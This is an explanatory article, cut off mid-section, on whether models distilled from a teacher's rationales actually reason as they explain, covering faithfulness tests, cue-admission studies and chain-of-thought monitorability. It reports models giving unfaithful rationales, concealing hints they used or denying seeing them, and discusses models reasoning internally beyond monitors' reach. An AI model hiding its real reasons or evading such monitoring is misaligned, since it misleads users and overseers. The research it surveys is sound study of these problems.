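# Do models trained to imitate another model's explanations reason the way they explain?

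## What does it mean to train a model on another model's explanations?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. The examples can be questions with bare answers, or they can include a rationale, which is text that gives reasons for the answer. Since about 2022, developers have often had a stronger model, called the teacher, write the rationales. The model trained on the teacher's text is called the student, and the procedure is a form of distillation.

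One motive is to get a small student model that is far cheaper to run than a large one. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, note that a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs at least 350 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The student also learns more per example from rationales than from answers, because rationales spell out knowledge, such as the formula for the area of a room, that it would otherwise have to infer from many answers. A student trained this way also learns to give reasons, in fluent prose picked up from another model, but it may not reach its answers for those reasons.

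### The pipeline and its loss

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. The developer gives the teacher questions with known answers, and the teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each. The developer then drops the examples the teacher answered wrongly and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Most of this work concerns chains of thought, which are rationales that a model writes step by step before it answers.

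Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) applied the filter in *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*. For each of three multiple-choice datasets, they showed a version of GPT-3 a handful of worked examples and sampled 30 rationales per training question. Discarding the rationales that led to a wrong answer removed 40.4%, 45.0% and 34.2% of them. The filter checks only the final answer, so a badly argued rationale that reaches the right option stays in the training data.

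Call the question *q*, the rationale *r* and the answer *a*. Fine-tuning changes the student's parameters so as to lower this loss, summed over the examples that survived the filter:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(q,r,a)} \log P(r, a \mid q) = -\sum_{(q,r,a)} \Big[ \log P(r \mid q) + \log P(a \mid q, r) \Big]$$

Here *P* is the probability the student assigns. Each of the two terms is a sum over tokens, and the student predicts each token from everything before it. A token the student assigns a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one it assigns a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

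The first term rewards the student for writing what the teacher wrote in reply to the question. The second rewards it for giving the right answer when given the question and the teacher's rationale. (In use, the student has only its own rationale.) Both terms depend only on the student's output probabilities, so students that compute the same probabilities in different ways get the same loss. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models for cybersecurity, gives an example in which some teachers wrote such compressed reasoning that a smaller student imitated the short form without learning the underlying computation.

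A rationale can be thousands of tokens long, while an answer may be only three or four, so the rationale usually accounts for most of the training loss. Some developers correct for this by giving reasoning tokens less weight. The *Feyospace-v1* team gave them a weight of 0.8 and answer tokens a weight of 1.

The student learns from text the teacher happened to produce, not from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Kajitsuka and colleagues give two practical reasons for this: those probabilities are often unavailable for proprietary models, and different model families split text into different tokens.

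### Three formats

Where the rationale appears in the training example limits how it could contribute to the answer. Hsieh and colleagues use an arithmetic problem as an illustration. Jesse's room measures 11 feet by 15 feet, and she already has 16 square feet of carpet. How much more does she need to cover the floor?

| Format | What the student reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then answer | The question | The floor is 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. She has 16, so she needs 165 − 16. The answer is 149. |
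| Answer, then rationale | The question | 149. The floor is 165 square feet and she already has 16. |
| Separate tasks | The question, with a prefix that asks for the label | 149 |
| | The question, with a prefix that asks for the rationale | The floor is 11 × 15 = 165 square feet, and she already has 16. |

In the first format, the student writes its working before its answer, so the working can influence the answer but may not. In the second, the student writes its answer, 149, before the explanation. The explanation therefore can't have influenced the answer, though it may still correctly describe how the student reached it.

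In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built both answer-first and explanation-first models. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer-first network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Its training loss gave the label loss a weight of 0.6 and the explanation loss a weight of 0.4. It got 83.96% of labels right, about the same as the 84.01% for the same network trained without explanations. The explanation-first design used two networks, one that wrote an explanation from the sentence pair and one that predicted the label from the explanation alone. The better version of this design got 81.71% of labels right.

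Putting the explanation first improved the explanations a good deal more than it hurt the labels. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test cases by hand. Among cases with the right label, they counted 34.68% of the answer-first explanations as correct, and 64.27% of the explanation-first ones. But the two networks differed in more than order. The explanation-first network had an attention mechanism, which lets it look back at individual words, and without that mechanism the figure was 49.8%. They had also selected the answer-first network for its labels alone.

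The two-network design guarantees that the label depends on the explanation, because the second network receives only the explanation as input. A current language model that writes a chain of thought still has the question in its context when it answers, so its answer need not depend on the chain of thought.

Hsieh and colleagues introduced the third format. One student learns to produce labels and rationales as two separate tasks, and the loss is the label loss plus λ times the rationale loss, where λ sets how much the rationales count. In deployment, the operator asks only for the label, so the student doesn't have to generate a rationale. On one benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters, trained on 80% of the available data, outperformed its teacher, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, use the same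 format with a plain sum of the two losses, and show the teacher the correct answer before asking it to explain. If a user asks such a student for an explanation, the student writes it in a separate run, which uses the same question and parameters as the first but need not contain the first run's answer.

### Where the rationales come from

People wrote the explanations in e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw both sentences and the correct label, and explained why the label was correct. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other describes an adult walking away empty-handed. A worker explained the label "contradiction" by writing that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

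Human explanations are expensive, so researchers soon began using explanations written by large models instead. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) used rationales from very large models to train student models with as few as 0.3 billion parameters, and Li and Hsieh introduced their methods within months, in 2023. These rationales were short, often two or three sentences.

The explanations used for training became much longer in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained largely by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, here mostly for correct final answers. R1 writes long chains of thought in which it checks and revises its work. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples, without using reinforcement learning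 on them. The average mathematics example was about 6,100 tokens long. The fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first attempt, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%.

That result prompted many other groups to assemble datasets from R1's chains of thought, mostly on mathematics and code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys these datasets. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, use the loss given above to train models on two public collections of machine-written traces, s1K (1,000 questions) and OpenThoughts3 (1.2 million examples).

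By 2026, developers routinely train models on borrowed explanations, which are rationales written by another model or a person. They often do this in a "cold start", a round of fine-tuning on collected traces that teaches a model to write readable reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for reasoning models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that many models start from chains of thought that their developers took from existing models, then filtered and polished. According to *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), developers of general-purpose models commonly distil the traces directly from strong teacher models.

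Two reports from the autumn of 2026 give an idea of the range:

- *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a coding model whose cold start used only tasks that the student had failed four times out of four and that its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had solved at least once in four attempts.
- *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a student of 0.6 billion parameters for a recommendation service. Its developers rejected teacher outputs whose reasoning and actions disagreed. Training raised the share of student outputs in a valid format from 1.0% to 99.8%, which is a large gain in form and no evidence about whether the student's own reasoning and actions agree.

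*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced one of its reinforcement-learning stages with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it. The older practice, training on text the teacher wrote, is valuable enough that companies guard against it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treated copying its models' exact reasoning as a safety risk. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on summaries. When a company hides the reasoning, outsiders can still train on the solution the teacher shows the public, as *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) does, but the text the student copies may then differ from the text in which the teacher worked out its answer.

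Distillation doesn't guarantee better answers either. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared students' scores on five mathematics benchmarks before and after distillation, and most students got worse, possibly because recent small models already reason well. Distillation usually did help on reasoning tasks where the teachers were far better than the students.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

R1's cold-start data shows that developers shape these texts for their readers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek took raw traces from an earlier model, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had people rewrite some in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek had the traces written in the first person because users find that more engaging, but it warns that the style may lead users to trust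 the model more than they should.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. A good argument for the right answer may not be faithful. By Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a sound argument for solving the task is independent of how the model decided.

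An example from natural language inference shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. The first sentence is "A man leans over a pickup truck", the second is "Nobody is touching the truck", and a model answers "contradiction". In the data behind e-SNLI, the word "nobody" appears mostly in contradictions, and a network given only the second sentence can get 67% of labels right. If the model has learned this shortcut, it still answers "contradiction" when the first sentence describes an empty car park instead, but its answer changes when "nobody" is removed from the second. The word "nobody" is then a decision feature, meaning a property of the input that changes the model's answer when it is changed, while the man is not. If the model explains that a man leaning over a truck is touching it, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that the second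 sentence contains "nobody" would be faithful, but no reader would accept it as a reason.

Camburu and colleagues found that such shortcuts are a poor basis for writing explanations. A network given only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. This is only limited evidence that a model that explains well isn't using the shortcut, because a model that sees both sentences could take its label from the shortcut and its explanation from the sentences.

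Jacovi and Goldberg write that a text generator trained on examples of explanations tends to produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. They also argue that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a rater who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Some distillation studies report such ratings, and those results measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Raters in the study by Li and colleagues preferred the student's rationales to those of a teacher a hundred times its size in 47% of comparisons, which is close to a tie, and Hendriks and colleagues had 117 participants judge their students' explanations.

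Jacovi and Goldberg view faithfulness as a matter of degree, so we should ask about distillation in those terms. When a student trained on another model's rationales produces a rationale and an answer, we can ask how far the features cited in the rationale overlap with the student's decision features for that answer. We can also ask whether training on the rationales increased this overlap, compared with the same model before training or with a student trained only on answers. Both questions concern the student's own decision, because a student can repeat word for word a rationale that is faithful to the teacher after reaching the same answer in a different way.

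## Why might a student learn the explanation but not the reasoning?

The fine-tuning loss depends only on the probabilities a student gives to the teacher's text. Two students can therefore have the same loss even if one decides as the teacher does and the other decides in some other way, so a low loss can't show which way of deciding a student has learned. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one theory and so can't show which is right.

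### A loan example

Suppose a bank uses a teacher model to decide loan applications. Each application gives the applicant's income, high or low, and postcode, A or B. The teacher approves applicants with high incomes and refuses the rest. Before every answer it writes "I decide on income," which is a faithful rationale. The bank wants a cheaper model, so it trains a student on 1,000 of the teacher's decisions. In all 1,000, applicants with high incomes live in postcode A and those with low incomes live in postcode B.

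Training could produce a student that approves applicants with high incomes, or one that approves applicants from postcode A. Call them the income student and the postcode student. Both write "I decide on income" and give the teacher's answer in every training case. Suppose each case has six tokens, five for the rationale (counting the full stop) and one for the answer, and both students assign every token a probability of 0.99. Each student's loss is then about 0.06 per case, or 60 in total. The bank now tests them on 100 new applications for which the two rules lead to different decisions, 50 from low earners in postcode A and 50 from high earners in postcode B.

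| | Income student | Postcode student |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 1,000 training cases | about 60 | about 60 |
| Training answers that match the teacher's | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New answers that match the teacher's | 100 | 0 |
| New answers that fit the stated reason | 100 | 0 |

The postcode student approves all 50 low earners and refuses all 50 high earners. Each time, it writes that it decides on income. The usual filter for correct answers wouldn't have caught this, and neither would people grading the rationales, since the two students write identical sentences.

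A few training cases in which postcode and income point to different answers would push the student towards income. If the postcode student gives the teacher's answer a probability of 0.01 in such a case, its answer adds about 4.6 to the loss, while the income student's adds 0.01. Ten such cases would add about 46 to a loss of 60, though a large student could memorise the ten exceptions instead of switching to income. Real features seldom coincide perfectly, so the example is extreme. But a developer has to suspect the postcode before looking for cases that separate it from income.

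A more informative rationale narrows the possibilities. Suppose the teacher writes "The income is high, so I approve." A student could copy the income from the form or guess it from the postcode, which works equally well in training. On the new cases, the guessing student would describe low earners as high earners, and anyone holding the application could see the mistake. A student that copied the income correctly could still answer by postcode and write "The income is low, so I approve." Or it could base its answer on the income it had written down, in which case it really would decide on income.

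The argument shows that good imitation isn't enough to infer that a student has learned the same reasoning, though students may not usually learn the wrong one. If a student already connects loans with income from its earlier training, it may well learn to use income during fine-tuning.

### How a real model adds

The two loan students give different answers once the features diverge, but a model's explanation can also be wrong about its method when the answers would be the same either way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trace how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60. A parallel path works out the last digit, which must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got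 the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this explanation completely omits the shortcuts the model used.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation with attribution graphs. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of features, internal patterns that each respond to something a person can often name, such as a number ending in 6. The graph for a prompt shows which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer. They can test a graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph implies.

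The method has serious limits. The stand-in only approximates the model, each graph covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues add that methods this detailed scale poorly, and that intervening on one part of a model can have unintended effects on others. In the addition case, the model explained itself after answering, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when a model writes out the carrying before it gives the sum.

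Still, the case shows how the mismatch can arise. Claude learned to explain addition from text by people, who explain it as carrying the one. It learned to add because training rewarded it for predicting correct sums, and nothing required the two skills to match. In that sense Claude's account of carrying is a borrowed explanation, though it comes from many human writers rather than one teacher. The practical harm is small, because the decision features are the digits of the two numbers under either method, and someone who checks the sum by carrying will get the right answer. An applicant whom the postcode student refuses is much worse off, because the student gives the wrong feature as its reason.

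Barez and colleagues think that the design of language models makes such mismatches likely. A model does many things in parallel, but its written explanation has to give one sequence of steps. To divide 24 by 3, it may simultaneously recall the answer as a memorised fact, recognise 24 from the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, then describe long division. If researchers block one route, another can still produce the answer. Much of this evidence comes from small models such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so it may not fully apply to larger ones. A student of that size could copy its teacher's step-by-step explanation while several routes of its own contribute to the answer.

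### When the text has to do some of the work

The opposing argument starts from the limit on how much a model can compute before it writes anything. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which standardly pass each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce the next token. When it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can start from it. If a student multiplies two eight-digit numbers correctly when it writes out the partial products but fails when it has to answer at once, the written products are evidently part of how it computes the answer. Barez and colleagues don't accept a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks, but they agree that it may be a necessary part of the computation in hard tasks.

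For a given student and a given kind of question, the argument holds under these conditions:

1. The student writes its rationale before its answer.
2. It can't reach the answer without writing, or with meaningless text of the same length in place of the rationale.
3. Neither the prompt nor the student's memory supplies the answer by another route.

If the student still answers correctly with its own rationale, the answer must depend on what the rationale contains.

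Extra tokens give a model extra computation even when they are meaningless. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once researchers added filler, such as a row of dots. So even if a model needs to write something to solve a problem, it doesn't necessarily need to write its reasons.

Another case from Lindsey and colleagues shows why the third condition is needed. They gave Claude a hard trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out a derivation before answering 4, but analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

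Even when all the conditions hold, they don't establish that the student's explanation is faithful. Suppose a loan application lists twenty debts at different interest rates, so the student has to write out the repayments to work out whether the applicant can afford the loan. Its answer would depend on that arithmetic. But the student can detect a postcode without writing anything, so it could do all the sums correctly and still refuse people from postcode B. Hard tasks force the student to write out the difficult part of the computation, but it can usually apply a bias without writing it down.

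The argument is stronger when the behavior to be detected is itself difficult, such as planning to cheat over many steps. This is one reason safety researchers monitor chains of thought, with a person or another model reading them for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading them for an intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

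### How much models can do without writing

The second condition depends on the student's ability to reason without writing, and in the largest models that ability has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears (defined in the full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*). Models with longer chains of thought generally scored higher. OpenAI also trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A small model that wrote more could nearly match the ability of a larger model that wrote less, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI reasons that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of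 its thinking can happen internally. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Results from 2026 support this. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence on perplexity and cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model runs its internal state through the same layers more than once, so it can take more sequential steps before writing a token.

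Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), they found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

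*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives an independent but less certain estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that Astra completes half the time without a chain of thought. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve properly. The analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them all. This lowered the estimate from two and a half hours to about 19 minutes, and their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on about half of real tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours, and would say only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes. The analysts had earlier forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

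The individual scores depend less on that assumption. On competition mathematics without written steps, GPT-5.5 got 39% right and Astra got 77%. Astra also followed chains of up to ten lookups, each depending on the one before, without a mistake, but it solved only 31% of sudokus. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised Astra's mathematics score by about 12 percentage points, so even in a very strong model, some of the benefit of extra text does not come from its content.

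### What each argument predicts for a student

The condition depends on what the student can do without writing, regardless of what its teacher can do, and most students are far smaller than GPT-6 Astra. A small student probably meets the condition on competition mathematics, but probably doesn't when it labels sentence pairs or simple loan applications.

If the loss doesn't determine how the student reaches its answers, rationales that closely resemble the teacher's should be weak evidence of which features the student uses to decide. Students with equally low losses should give different answers when an experimenter separates features that coincided in training, and some of those answers should conflict with the students' stated reasons. Training cases that separate the features should do more to teach the teacher's reasoning than better-written rationales would. The argument would matter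 much less in practice if students trained on rationales nearly always learned to use the teacher's features, even where the data allowed others.

If hard tasks force a student to use its rationale, then changing the rationale should change the student's answers to questions it can't solve without writing one, and should have much less effect on its answers to questions it can. On a fixed set of questions, this dependence should shrink as students get better at reasoning without writing. If a student failed without writing but did just as well with filler as with its own rationale, that would be evidence against the argument. The argument doesn't apply to students that answer first and explain afterwards.

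Both arguments can apply to the same student. For example, a loan model that has to write out its sums could change its decision if someone alters a repayment figure in its working, and also if someone alters the postcode on the form.

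## How can one test whether an explanation matches the decision?

Nobody has a complete record of the computation behind a large model's answer, so researchers mostly test explanations against the model's behaviour. They change one thing, such as a word in the question or a sentence in the rationale, and check whether the answer changes. An unfaithful explanation can pass any one of these tests, so it is important to know what each result rules out.

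### Can an observer predict the model's answers?

An explanation that gives a model's real reasons should help someone predict what the model will answer. Researchers measure this as simulatability. A simulator, who can be a person or another model, predicts the model's answers from the inputs alone and then again with the explanations:

$$\text{simulatability} = \text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, e) - \text{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

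Here *x* is the input, *e* is the explanation and *ŷ* is the model's answer. Acc is the share of the model's answers that the simulator predicts correctly. The simulator has to predict what the model answered, even when that answer is wrong.

An explanation can raise this score just by revealing the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A simulator can match "exhausted" to "exhaustion" without learning anything about how the model chose its answer.

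Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this measure, about 85% of the human explanations in a dataset of commonsense questions leak, and about 97% of those in e-SNLI. They don't regard leakage as a fault, since a good reason usually points to its conclusion, but they want to know what else the explanation contributes. Their leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the average gain among leaking explanations and the average gain among non-leaking ones, weighted equally:

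$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{leaking}} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{non-leaking}} g_i\right)$$

There are *n*₁ leaking and *n*₀ non-leaking explanations. The gain *g* is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a simulator reads 100 explanations, of which 80 leak:

| | Cases | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain in points |
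|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 95% | +35 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| All | 100 | 60% | 86% | +26 |

The raw gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is (35 − 10) / 2 = 12.5, because it gives the 20 explanations that misled the simulator the same total weight as the 80 that leaked.

On e-SNLI, one model chose each answer before writing its explanation. A simulator that saw these explanations predicted 99.97% of the model's answers, but the model's LAS was only 4.34 points, about the same as for human explanations (4.31). A version that explained without reference to its answer scored −15.83, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. Since the first model answered before explaining, its higher score shows that the explanation carries information about the answer, but not that the model used the explanation to choose the answer.

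The equal weighting also makes the score noisy. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the result. The best model's LAS on e-SNLI was 6.74, with a margin of error of 4.53. The score also depends on the simulator. Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model from Google, and checked it by having three members of their team act as the simulator on 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but the case-by-case gains correlated less well (0.29). Crowd workers also rated the explanations for quality. Their ratings didn't follow the LAS scores, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked.

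### Predicting answers to new questions

Testing on the original inputs can't show which feature a model used when two features always occur together, such as income and postcode in the loan example. The simulator needs counterfactual inputs, versions of the original with something changed. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test that uses such inputs. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect the model to answer yes when asked whether penguins can fly, and the experimenter can check whether it does.

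Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models read the explanation and write related questions whose answers it might imply.
3. People judge what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. The experimenters discard the questions for which it implies nothing.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the experimenters compare its answers with the implied ones.

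Precision is the share of the remaining questions, *C*\*, on which the answer people inferred, *h*(*x′*), matches the model's actual answer, *o*(*x′*):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*\*. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork", because it implies answers to more varied questions. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, so a more general explanation is about as likely to be right as a narrower one.

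GPT-4 failed one of these checks on a question about Casablanca. It said a bacon sandwich would be hard to get there because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find. Explaining before answering, rather than afterwards, made no clear difference to the precision of GPT-4's explanations. On a set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, precision was 81.1% when it explained first and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people preferred, the figures were 93.0% and 91.5%.

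To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model explain wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. Precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, and the ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Disagreement among raters can't account for this, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make the explanations more accurate about the model.

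However, judging what an explanation implies is hard. The human judges' agreement was 0.504 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.265 on the other task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Precision also has no baseline, so a model that usually answers factual questions correctly will look predictable to anyone who reads a true explanation, even one the model didn't write.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests how much an explanation helps predict a model's answers by subtracting a baseline in which no explanation is given. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini, acting as the simulator, then predicted each model's second answer from its first, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

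The models wrote some of the explanations. Others came from feature attribution, which measures how much each part of the input influenced an answer. Here, this meant altering parts of the passage and recording how the output changed. A fixed template then turned the most influential parts into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

| Explanation shown to the simulator | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points (range over three models) |
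|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word or short span | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's own chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The reworded evidence read more fluently than the template but was much less useful to the simulator. A sentence selected by attribution helped the simulator more than the explanation the model gave after its decision.

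The chains of thought did best, but partly because they summarised the passage. From one of them, the simulator could tell that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, so it correctly predicted that the model would decline to give a founding date for the latter. Llama's chains of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the gain came from information about the task rather than about Llama. Without this comparison, a simulatability score is not evidence that an explanation describes one particular model.

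### Does the model admit to a planted cue?

Simulatability tests can miss a feature that the explanation leaves out, because the new questions often concern what the explanation mentions. An experimenter can instead add a cue to the prompt, which is a hint that points to a particular answer, and so know which feature to look for. If the model switches to that answer, the cue was a decision feature, and the experimenter checks whether the rationale mentions it.

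Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in the worked examples at the start of a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, a cue that a reader could easily overlook. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for the real question, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the position.

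Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length, using more explicit cues such as a statement that the answer is C. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases from the same study in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer depended on one.

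These rates cover only the questions on which the cue changed the answer. Write *h* for the hinted answer, *ŷ* for the model's answer without the cue and *ŷ*ₕ for its answer with it:

$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases where } \hat{y} \neq h,\ \hat{y}_h = h \text{ and the rationale mentions the cue}}{\text{number of cases where } \hat{y} \neq h \text{ and } \hat{y}_h = h}$$

Suppose an experimenter adds a cue to 1,000 questions, the model switches to the answer the cue suggests on 200 of them, and 50 of those 200 rationales mention the cue. The admission rate is 25%, which excludes the 800 questions where the model didn't switch.

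How often a model mentions hints depends heavily on the hints used. Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 39% in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues. In the same 2025 study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had not trained to reason at length, mentioned them only 7% of the time. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, but a gap as large as the one between R1 and V3 within a single study is informative.

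Deciding whether a rationale mentions a cue is also error-prone. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a language model as the judge, as most such studies do. Because mentions were rare, the judge could agree with their own labels 80% of the time even though only 36% of the rationales it flagged mentioned the cue, and it found only 31% of those that did. Searching for keywords isn't a reliable substitute, since a model may mention the cue only at the end, to compare it with an answer it reached some other way.

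A model could always report that a professor had suggested the answer and still invent every other step of its rationale, so even a perfect admission rate would not show that the rest is accurate. In a related test, the experimenter inserts words into the question that flip the model's answer, then checks whether the explanation reflects them. The inputs in this test are closer to ordinary ones, but it still checks for only one factor at a time.

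### Does changing the rationale change the answer?

When a model writes its rationale before its answer, an experimenter can edit the rationale and have the model answer again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used four kinds of edit to test for three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains of thought per question.

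They first truncated each chain after every sentence, starting with an empty chain, and asked for the answer at each point. If the model gives the same answer wherever they cut, the rest of the text had no influence on it. The chain may then be a post hoc rationalisation, meaning reasons composed after a decision they did not produce. Let *s*(*t*) be the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees only a fraction *t* of its chain. The area over this curve (AOC) summarises the result:

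$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - s(t)\big)\, dt$$

An AOC of 0 means that truncation never changed the answer, and higher values mean that the model relied more on the text.

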